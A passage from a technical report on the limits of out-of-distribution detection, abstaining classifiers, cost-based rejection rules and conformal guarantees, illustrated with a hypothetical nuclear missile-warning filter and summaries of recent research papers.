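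where *t* is the threshold and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. An AUROC of 0.90 means that *d* is 1.81. Accepting 95% of familiar events puts *t* at 1.64, and the detector then catches Φ(0.17), or about 57%, of unfamiliar inputs. If the center tolerates only one needless flag a month, *t* rises to 3.61 and the share caught falls to about 4%.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and detectors. The AUROC values of 0.78 and 0.96 are close to ASH's scores on near and far inputs in the ImageNet benchmark.

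| Needless flags a month | Share caught, AUROC 0.78 | Share caught, AUROC 0.90 | Share caught, AUROC 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 29% | 57% | 80% |
| 65 | 11% | 30% | 56% |
| 30 | 7% | 21% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 4% | 13% |

These figures come from a model and do not measure any real warning system. The model fits some benchmark results at the standard threshold. The image-and-text detector had an FPR95 of 60.9% on near images and 18.2% on far ones, and the model gives 59% and 17% based on the reported AUROCs of 0.842 and 0.967. The bottom row of the table is much less certain, because it depends on the strangest one in 6,500 familiar events, and real data often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. If more familiar events were that extreme, the detector would need an even higher threshold and would catch even fewer unfamiliar events.

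Whether 325 flags a month are too many depends on what a flag does. Operators already examine about 217 tracks a day, so examining 11 of them more carefully would add little work, but convening a conference of commanders 11 times a day would be intolerable. Either way, almost all the flags would be needless. If five events a month were unfamiliar, the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would flag about three of them, less than 1% of all its flags.

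### Atypical is not the same as out-of-distribution

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Feature-based methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the input's features in the network are from those of the training data. Methods based on the final scores, such as maximum softmax probability, measure how unsure the network is about which label to give.

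A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs learns the features that differ between them. Its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, and an aeroplane may happen to have the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell apart photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the features it computed for them overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could have learned to distinguish cats from dogs, but its training didn't reward it for doing so.

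In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues tested how well any detector could do with the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no detector has in use. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups in the harder test sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because the oracle was limited to a straight boundary and a more flexible one might have done better.

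Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't know which features to keep.

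Methods based on the final scores failed both when the network was unsure about familiar images and when it was confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is often unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the familiar images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, although no ImageNet label fitted the textures. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and three related scores all averaged above 60%.

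The same problem appeared with text. Researchers trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on examples from a different collection. With each of the four scores, it classified at least 95% of those examples as familiar.

The same argument applies to ensembles, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In a small experiment with three labels, a method that estimates this uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. Adding a million ordinary tracks to a warning archive might therefore make an ensemble's models agree more without making them better at recognising a new missile.

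The experiments show that these failures are common and explain how they arise, but they don't show that detectors are useless. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Atypical features are often a sign of an unfamiliar input, so a score based on them can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what its users want. But this sign is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, and users can't tell from the score when it has failed. The experiments don't settle whether any method could do better in principle, which is a mathematical question.

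### Why estimating density does not solve it

A density model avoids the cat-and-dog problem because it learns what the training data look like instead of how to separate labels. But a low density is not the same as a high probability of being unfamiliar. By Bayes' theorem, that probability depends on the ratio

*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*),

and the density model supplies only the bottom half. The top half describes unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has collected.

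Li and colleagues illustrate this with one feature. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data gives the values −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The model's AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left would rank larger values as more unfamiliar, and would be the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.92.

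The researchers found the same conflict in real data. When they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it steadily improved at detecting unfamiliar images. A modern image-generating model detected unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but did badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures from noisy versions even though it hadn't trained on them.

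In the late 2010s, several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues, found that density models could give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. The two can differ greatly when there are many features. If 100 independent features each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point with the highest density has zero for every feature, but almost every real example lies about 10 units away from it. A typicality test based on distance would flag the all-zero input. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on what the test measures, because a test based on the average of the features would pass the same input.

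### Missing information and unused information

A detector can fail because the network's features lack the information needed to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, or because the detector doesn't use that information when it is there. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) introduces a benchmark for distinguishing these cases, though in a field far from missile warning. The networks predict physical properties of crystals, such as stiffness, and the unfamiliar inputs are materials with a different composition or structure from those in the training data, for example nitrides when the network trained on everything else.

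Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors across 264 combinations of task, network and type of novelty. The detectors performed close to chance, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. Yu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar materials. If the probe can separate the two, the network's features contain the information needed to tell them apart.

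On three of the five tasks, the probe did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.50. A more flexible probe gave nearly the same results, so the first probe's simplicity probably doesn't explain its failure. On the other two tasks, the probe averaged 0.60, but its results varied widely. In some cases it separated the groups almost perfectly while the best detector scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

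Yu and colleagues offer a physical explanation. Refractive index depends strongly on a material's composition, so a network that predicts it is likely to retain information about composition. Resistance to compression can depend on broader properties such as density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well while discarding the details that would identify a new kind of material. A missile classifier could discard useful details in the same way. If brightness alone separated the missiles in its training data from the gas flares, its features might contain little information about motion, and no detector that relied on those features could flag an unusual trajectory.

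The boundary between the two kinds of failure depends on which detector the probe is compared with. Yu and colleagues used the average detector. Against the best detector, the probe's advantage on the two favourable tasks falls below their cutoff, and both tasks would count as mixed. The networks also predict quantities instead of assigning labels, which may make their features less suitable for detectors designed for classifiers. The test would still be worth repeating on a missile classifier, because developers could use the result to decide whether to improve the detector or retrain the network.

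When the networks predicted less accurately on unfamiliar materials, detectors tended to do better as the loss of accuracy grew. This suggests that the most harmful kinds of unfamiliar input may be somewhat easier to detect, although detecting an unfamiliar input is a different task from detecting a wrong prediction.

### Outlier training, larger models and named faults

One response to these failures is to give the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, a method called outlier exposure. The network learns to label familiar inputs correctly and to spread its probability evenly across all labels for the outliers. In training, it minimises

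average error on familiar inputs + α × average distance from an even spread on outliers,

where the number α controls how much the outliers count. The hope is that the network will also be unsure about outliers it has never met.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, training with outliers raised the near AUROC on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 kinds of object, from 0.803 to 0.883. The baseline was ordinary training with maximum softmax probability. On a 200-label version of ImageNet, the near score rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and the far score fell from 0.901 to 0.890. The researchers attribute the large gain on CIFAR-100 to outliers that resembled one of the near test sets.

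Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave a network an extra label for "anything else". They trained it on keyboards and porcupines as familiar objects, and on cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they are like cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In their tests, outlier exposure also reduced a network's accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. In missile warning, a network trained this way could flag strange debris more often but make more mistakes about a known missile seen through cloud.

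Larger networks with more varied training data detect out-of-distribution inputs better. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, a standard network with 26 million parameters had an FPR95 of 80.2% with its best detector, while one with 6.7 billion had 64.4%. Even the largest of the 12 networks Li and colleagues compared had an oracle error above 5% on a hard near-OOD set.

Part of the gain may come from the networks' earlier training on images of the "unfamiliar" objects. Li and colleagues noticed a sudden jump in AUROC for networks whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the unfamiliar test images came. Such training helps with sorting photographs, because the internet has pictures of almost everything, but it would help much less with the infrared signature of a secret missile.

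Detectors improved most when they had information about exactly what to look for. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that match images to written names. With only the 1,000 familiar names, the models had an average FPR95 of 77.8%. They then added names for unfamiliar things and flagged photographs that matched one of those names more closely than any familiar name. Names from a general dictionary lowered the average to 74.6%. A language model's suggestions of 20 close relatives for each familiar object lowered it to 58.6%. With the correct names of all the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%.

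The models' features therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the main obstacle was that no one knew in advance what the unfamiliar objects would be. This supports building a separate detector for each fault that people can name. The remedies for the moon echoes of 1960 and the faulty messages of 1980 took this approach. A modern warning center could list sunlight at particular angles, research rockets, falling debris and leaked exercise data, and test a detector for each.

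Developers can extend the list to a missile they have never observed if intelligence agencies know roughly how it will fly. They can simulate its track and train a detector on the result, although the detector's performance will depend on how good the simulation is. For a missile that nobody has anticipated, the center would still have to rely on a general detector, and it would have no examples for measuring how often that detector fails.

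## Selective classification: when declining to answer lowers the error rate

A selective classifier computes a label and a confidence score for every input, but gives the label only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. Abstention lowers the error rate only if the classifier would have been wrong more often on the inputs it declines than on those it answers, so the value of abstention depends on how well the score ranks inputs by their chance of error.

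### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier labels, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = labels given / all inputs

selective risk = wrong labels given / labels given.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten tracks from most to least confident, and only its labels for the fourth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold makes it label one more track at a time, starting from the top of the ranking.

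| Tracks labelled | Coverage | Wrong labels | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here, declining to label the two most doubtful tracks cuts the error rate from 30% to 12.5%. Declining a few more raises it again, because the classifier is confidently wrong about the fourth track, and that error becomes a larger share of the remaining labels as correct ones are withheld.

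The selective risk averaged over all ten levels of coverage is 0.141, compared with 0.065 for a perfect ranking. The difference, 0.076, is the added risk from the poor ranking. Researchers often compare classifiers by this excess because the plain average also depends on how accurate a classifier is before it declines any cases.

A filter with a low selective risk can still make disastrous errors. One that labelled every track "false" would have a selective risk below 0.1% but miss every missile. A sensible rule for abstaining therefore has to account for how harmful each kind of error is.

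### Chow's rule

The best rule for errors of equal cost goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Give every wrong label a cost of 1, every right label a cost of 0 and every abstention a cost of *c*. If the most likely label has probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The classifier should give the label if that is less than *c*, which means

*p* > 1 − *c*,

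and abstain otherwise. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that lets *c* vary from one input to the next. That would suit a warning center, where a delay costs more when a missile is closer.

With two labels and a *c* of 0.2, the classifier labels a track "real" if the probability that it is real is above 80%, "false" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter as long as it is on the right side of the threshold. A track at 88% gets the same label as one at 96%. If *c* is 0.5 or more, the classifier never abstains, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

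### When the two errors have different costs

A false alarm and a missed attack need not be equally bad. As *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) observes, the thresholds for abstaining change when the costs of the two errors differ. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed attack, *R* the cost of abstaining and *p* the probability of an attack given the evidence. The expected costs are

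- (1 − *p*)*F* for reporting an attack,
- *pM* for reporting no attack,
- *R* for abstaining.

Let *p* be the probability of an attack, and let *F*, *M* and *R* be the losses from a false alarm, a missed attack and an abstention. Reporting an attack has a lower expected loss than abstaining if (1 − *p*)*F* < *R*, so the classifier should report one if *p* > 1 − *R*/*F*. Reporting no attack has a lower expected loss than abstaining if *pM* < *R*, so the classifier should report none if *p* < *R*/*M*. If *p* is between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*, it should abstain.

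The classifier should abstain for some values of *p* only if *R*, the penalty for abstaining, is less than *FM*/(*F* + *M*). If *R* is greater, the classifier should always answer, and should report an attack whenever *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose *F* and *M* are both 1,000,000 and *R* is 1,000. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. The classifier then reports no attack when the probability of attack is below 0.1%, reports an attack when it is above 99.9%, and abstains in between.

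The evidence needed to reach a 99.9% probability of attack depends on the prior, the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the evidence. If one track in ten million belongs to an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999,999. A probability of 99.9% is odds of 999 to 1. The evidence must therefore be 999 × 9,999,999, or about ten billion, times as likely if there is an attack as if there is none. The table repeats this calculation for other penalties.

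| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed attack | Cost of abstaining | Abstains between | Evidence needed to stop reporting "no attack" | Evidence needed to report an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% and 99.9% | 10,000 to 1 | 10 billion to 1 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 10% and 90% | 1.1 million to 1 | 90 million to 1 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% and 99.999% | 10,000 to 1 | 1 trillion to 1 |
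| 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001% and 99.9% | 100 to 1 | 10 billion to 1 |

Assigning more harm to a false alarm raises only the upper threshold, and assigning more harm to a missed attack lowers only the lower one. Someone who fears both errors should therefore want the system to abstain over a wider range, provided that abstaining still does little harm. In a nuclear crisis, that depends on who takes over the case and how many minutes are left.

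Even a perfect infrared classifier could not provide evidence of ten billion to one. About 1 track in 1,201 is a real launch, so knowing for certain that a track is a missile would multiply the probability of an attack by about 1,200, to 0.012%. With the costs in the first row, the right report would still be "no attack", because test launches and research rockets are much more common than attacks. The rest of the evidence would have to come from where the missile is heading, how many others are in the air and what is happening politically. In a crisis the prior would be higher. If it were 1 in 1,000, evidence of about a million to one would be enough.

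Chow's rule also assumes that the true probability is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls this impossible in practice. With a threshold of 99.9%, an overconfident classifier that puts the probability of an attack at 99.95% when it is really 95% would report an attack when it should abstain. The paper describes an alternative that skips the probabilities, measures the error rates at many pairs of thresholds, and chooses the pair with the lowest total cost. One version also limits the share of abstentions, which would help a center with few operators. But measuring the rate of missed attacks requires examples of attacks, which would have to be simulated.

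Another option is to use a range of possible values for *p*. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) derives a rule that limits the worst-case regret, the excess loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Under its assumptions, the classifier answers when every value in the range leads to the same answer and otherwise abstains. For an unfamiliar track, a range that reflects the uncertainty about *p* might be very wide, and the classifier would abstain even if its single best estimate was extreme.

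### The gap between real and ideal abstention

In the example with ten tracks, a perfect ranking would have allowed the classifier to label seven of them without a mistake. In general, if *a* is the classifier's accuracy when it labels everything, the best possible accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 if *c* is no more than *a*, and *a*/*c* if *c* is larger. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. They show that it is no larger than the sum of five terms:

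gap ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc.

ε_Bayes comes from ambiguous evidence, such as the faint tracks seen through cloud, for which no score can pick out the correct guesses. ε_approx arises when the model is too simple to learn the best available rule. ε_rank is the accuracy lost because the score ranks likely errors above likely correct labels. ε_stat is chance variation in a finite test set, and halving it takes four times as many test cases. ε_misc covers imperfect training and any difference between the training conditions and those in use.

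The sum is an upper limit and does not divide a measured gap into exact shares. The terms also interact, since a larger network often both learns a better rule and ranks its errors better.

Ambiguity can account for much of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot gave multiple-choice exam questions to a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model. The average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, judged by how far people and models agreed. A better confidence score would not remove the part of that difference that comes from the questions themselves.

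Temperature scaling corrects the stated confidence but hardly affects the gap. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports the following results for two networks trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

| Method | Small network: calibration error | Small network: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
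| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of doubtful examples during training, left most of the calibration error in place but slightly improved the ranking of errors. The ensemble improved both calibration and ranking.

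With three or more labels, temperature scaling can occasionally change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, though this needs an unusual pattern of scores. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the first input has the higher confidence (57.6% against 51.2%), but at a temperature of 3, the second does (42.8% against 41.1%).

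More elaborate recalibration is not clearly better. The thesis recommends some methods that sort scores into bins or rescale each label individually, because they can change the ranking. The separate paper advises against both kinds, citing experiments in which they made the ranking worse.

Developers can test for a poor confidence ranking by training a second network to predict the first network's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the first one's own confidence does, the features contain useful information that the confidence score leaves out. On CIFAR-100, the second network improved considerably on the softmax confidence of a single network but added almost nothing to an ensemble. A warning center could run this test on its archive, but the results would mostly cover mistakes on false tracks because the archive has so few real missiles.

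The gap between actual and ideal accuracy widened when conditions changed. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs and a cancer detector on tissue samples from a hospital outside its training data. As the distortion increased, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below the ideal, meaning the classifier answered more of the cases it got wrong and declined more that it would have labeled correctly. A threshold chosen on archived tracks could therefore let through many more errors under new conditions.

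These measurements weight every error equally, and Rabanser and Papernot leave errors that differ in seriousness to later work. A classifier with a small gap could still make most of its remaining errors on real missiles. A small gap on a test set also does not guarantee a maximum error rate in operation. That guarantee requires formal bounds, which hold only under certain conditions.

### Ranking by the odds of being right

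Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's label is right and that it is wrong. Among all the rules that decline the same share of correct labels, the lemma identifies the one that accepts the fewest wrong ones. That rule ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio

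*s*(*x*) = *p*_right(*x*) / *p*_wrong(*x*),

where *p*_right(*x*) is how common the features *x* are among correctly labelled inputs and *p*_wrong(*x*) is how common they are among mislabelled ones. If certain features appear in 2% of correctly labelled tracks and 0.1% of mislabelled ones, the ratio is 20.

Softmax confidence would give the same ranking if it equalled the true chance of a correct answer for every input. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition because it only requires confidence to match average accuracy at each confidence level.

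Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from the training data. They separate the examples that the classifier labelled correctly from those it got wrong. In their nearest-neighbour version, *u* is the distance from a new input to nearby correct examples, *v* is the distance to nearby wrong ones, and the score is

log(*v*/*u*).

Distances of 2 and 6 give a score of log 3, or about 1.1, so the input looks safe to label. Reversing the distances changes the score to about −1.1. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector does not account for whether the classifier labelled the nearby examples correctly.

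Heng and Soh also combined their scores with the margin, the difference between the classifier's two highest raw scores. They tested these methods on CLIP (a model that matches images to written labels), EVA (a conventional image classifier) and a smaller language model that classified Amazon reviews. The test sets included sketches, distorted photographs and reviews from changed conditions. In the table, 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a ranking no better than random.

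| Score | CLIP, average of seven image sets | EVA, average of four image sets | Amazon reviews under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.573 | 0.428 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbour | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Likelihood-ratio nearest neighbour | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Likelihood-ratio nearest neighbour plus margin | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

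On CLIP, separating right from wrong examples more than halved the nearest-neighbour score. The margin alone, which needs no stored examples, gave most of the same improvement over softmax confidence. On reviews the gains were small, and even the best combination, a related distance score with softmax confidence, reached only 0.387.

The method needs examples of the classifier's mistakes, and in a warning system the most important ones may not exist. The False Track Reduction filter reportedly discarded no real event in its proof-of-concept study, which would leave developers with no mislabelled missiles from which to estimate *p*_wrong, only false tracks that the filter had labelled "real". The resulting score could help an operator find false tracks more quickly, but it would include no information about how the filter misses missiles.

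### Why a good novelty detector can be bad at finding errors

On CLIP, the energy score did worse than chance at ranking wrong answers below correct ones. It detects unfamiliar images fairly well, though, and in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues it beat softmax confidence on inputs far from the ImageNet training data. The two tests used different networks, so they are only loosely comparable, but other researchers have found the same conflict between detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar images.

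*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used a single score, the maximum softmax probability, to detect both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, and offered it as a baseline for others to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger and colleagues, 2022) compared it with newer methods across a realistic range of causes of failure, and none beat it overall. Softmax scores were the best or close to it on familiar images and on every kind of shift except new kinds of object.

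Detecting unfamiliar inputs conflicts with detecting errors because a classifier can label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the rocket launched from a barge, which the classifier labels correctly, and accept the faint tracks seen through cloud, whose labels are little better than guesses. A good detector of errors would accept the rocket and reject the tracks.

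Training can make the conflict worse. Outlier exposure teaches a network to be unsure about unfamiliar examples, but it also narrows the range of its confidence on familiar inputs, so right and wrong labels end up with similar confidence. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, say this is why the method fails at finding errors.

In networks that identify human actions from video and from optical flow, a record of movement between frames, softmax confidence found errors better than the energy score on three of the four datasets and about equally well on the other. On one large dataset, the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.046 with softmax confidence and 0.066 with energy.

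Liu and colleagues' networks combined two or more types of input, which gave them another sign of error. The combined prediction was sometimes less confident than the prediction from one input alone, and this happened considerably more often when the network's label was wrong, probably because the inputs conflicted. An operator could use a similar sign if infrared data alone gave "missile" with 95% confidence but infrared and radar together gave it with only 60%. Training the networks to avoid such drops improved error detection. A warning system that used this training should probably still display each sensor's result separately, because the training is designed to make visible conflicts rarer.

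### Attempts to do both

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for the information that softmax confidence leaves out. One of their networks describes an image with 768 features, which softmax confidence reduces to a single number. Around any given image, the features can change slightly in 767 independent directions while the confidence stays practically the same. A detector that measures distances between features can respond to these changes.

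A detector that compares images with training examples mostly repeated information already in the softmax score. When the detector was used alone, comparing each image only with examples of its predicted label, instead of the whole training set, raised its AUROC for finding errors by 5.6 points. When it was combined with softmax confidence, the same change added only about 0.2 points, because both scores already reflected how clearly the image belonged to one class.

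Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, removes the main directions in which the training features vary. In what remains, it measures the distance to correctly labelled examples with the same predicted label. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles among correctly labelled inputs and combines them as

*w* ln *s*_softmax + (1 − *w*) ln *s*_distance,

where a low percentile is a bad sign and developers choose the weight *w* on familiar data.

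Suppose *w* is 0.8. One track is at the 60th percentile for confidence but only the 1st for distance, so its score is −1.33. A second track is at the 30th percentile for confidence and the 50th for distance, so its score is −1.10. The combined score ranks the first track as more doubtful, whereas softmax confidence alone would rank the second as more doubtful.

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed condition, measured by excess area under the risk–coverage curve. In the worst case, it lost only 0.0002 of AUROC. But its gains could also be small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one network. The larger gain was for the version whose softmax confidence ranked errors less well. The method is therefore a lightweight and fairly safe addition, though it can't make up for features that lack the necessary information.

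*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes keeping the two scores separate and accepting a label only if the input passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence. It also proposes measures that evaluate the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the detection of misclassifications together. In one test, a training method called CutMix made a network slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar. But it made the network worse at ranking its own errors on familiar photographs, and it scored below ordinary training on the joint measures.

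Using two scores helped substantially when the unfamiliar images were far from the training data but only marginally when they were near. One of the measures of this benefit uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so by that measure two scores can never do worse than one. A warning center would have to choose its thresholds in advance, without examples of the unfamiliar missile, and could easily choose badly.

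The joint measures also count every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. This makes sense for a network that can only label objects such as fish and bicycles, because any label it gives a handwritten digit is wrong. But a missile filter's labels, "real" and "false", also apply to unfamiliar tracks. If the filter correctly labelled the barge launch "real", these measures would count that as an error.

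Two separate scores could still help an operator judge whether a track's stated probability is reliable enough for Chow's rule.

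## What can be guaranteed, and how much testing it would take

The failure rates in the earlier sections were measured on particular test sets, and a warning system would receive other inputs. A statistical guarantee limits how often a method will err on any future inputs that meet stated conditions. Several such guarantees exist for classifiers that abstain, but all of them depend on examples that resemble the future inputs in some way, and examples of real missiles are scarce.

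### A limit on errors among the answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a confidence threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit. Developers need a finished classifier and a sample of labelled examples that it did not train on. At a given threshold, they count the answers the classifier gives, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *e*. They then find the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

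Σⱼ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *e*, C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* items out of *m*, and δ is a small probability such as 0.1%. The true error rate is at most *b*, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The method tries about a dozen thresholds and divides δ among them, because several attempts give luck more chances.

With about 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a limit of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, the resulting classifier answered 78.6% of a separate test set, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. When the same network had to answer every time, it was wrong on about 6.5% of photographs.

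The proof assumes that the labelled examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. In use, the method needs only the new input, but it would not detect a change in the distribution. The limit also applies to errors averaged over all answers and doesn't cover missed missiles separately. To limit those, developers would have to repeat the calculation using only real missiles, so the thousands of false tracks in the archive would not count towards *m*.

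### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of labels instead of a single one and limits how often the set leaves out the correct label. Developers choose a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the label's softmax probability. They calculate this score for the correct label of each of *n* calibration examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the accepted failure rate, the cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

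With 99 examples and an α of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. At least 95% of the time, it falls in the first 95 places, so the set contains the correct label. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the examples and the new input is equally likely.

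A missile filter could treat a set with one label, {real} or {false}, as an answer and the set {real, false} as an abstention. The guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the error rate among the answers alone can be much higher. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tracks get both labels and the other 100 get one label, which is wrong half the time. The correct label is in 950 of the 1,000 sets, which meets a 95% guarantee, but 50 of the filter's 100 answers are wrong.

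Developers can calibrate on real missiles alone to limit how often the prediction set omits "real" for a real missile. With 99 real missiles, the strictest useful limit is 1%. To meet a stricter one, the method would have to put "real" in every set, so it would never dismiss a track. Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to known changes in the inputs by giving more weight to examples that have become more common. Reweighting doesn't help with a missile unlike any in the archive.

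### Abstaining under an arbitrary shift

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds whatever distribution the new inputs come from. They call the setting PQ learning, where *P* is the distribution of the training examples and *Q* is the distribution of the new inputs. The learner gets labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled examples from *Q*. It may abstain, but it has to label nearly all inputs from *P* and make few errors on inputs from *Q*.

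Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for other rules of the same kind that agree with it on the training examples but disagree with it on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever such a rule disagrees, and repeats the search until it finds no more. Suppose the missiles in an archive burned for 170 to 190 seconds, and its fires lasted less than 60 seconds or more than 600. A rule that labels tracks "real" if they last 70 to 300 seconds fits the archive, and so does a rule that requires 160 to 300 seconds. If the new data contain many events of 120 seconds, the two rules disagree about them, so Rejectron abstains.

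Any classifier makes some errors, and an adversary who finds one can repeat it indefinitely. The learner needs unlabelled examples in advance because a large cluster of copies looks unusual even if each copy looks ordinary. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained on lower-case letters was tested on a mix of lower-case and capital letters, and the method abstained mostly on the capitals.

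The theorem gives the price of this protection. With *n* examples of each kind, let

ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*.

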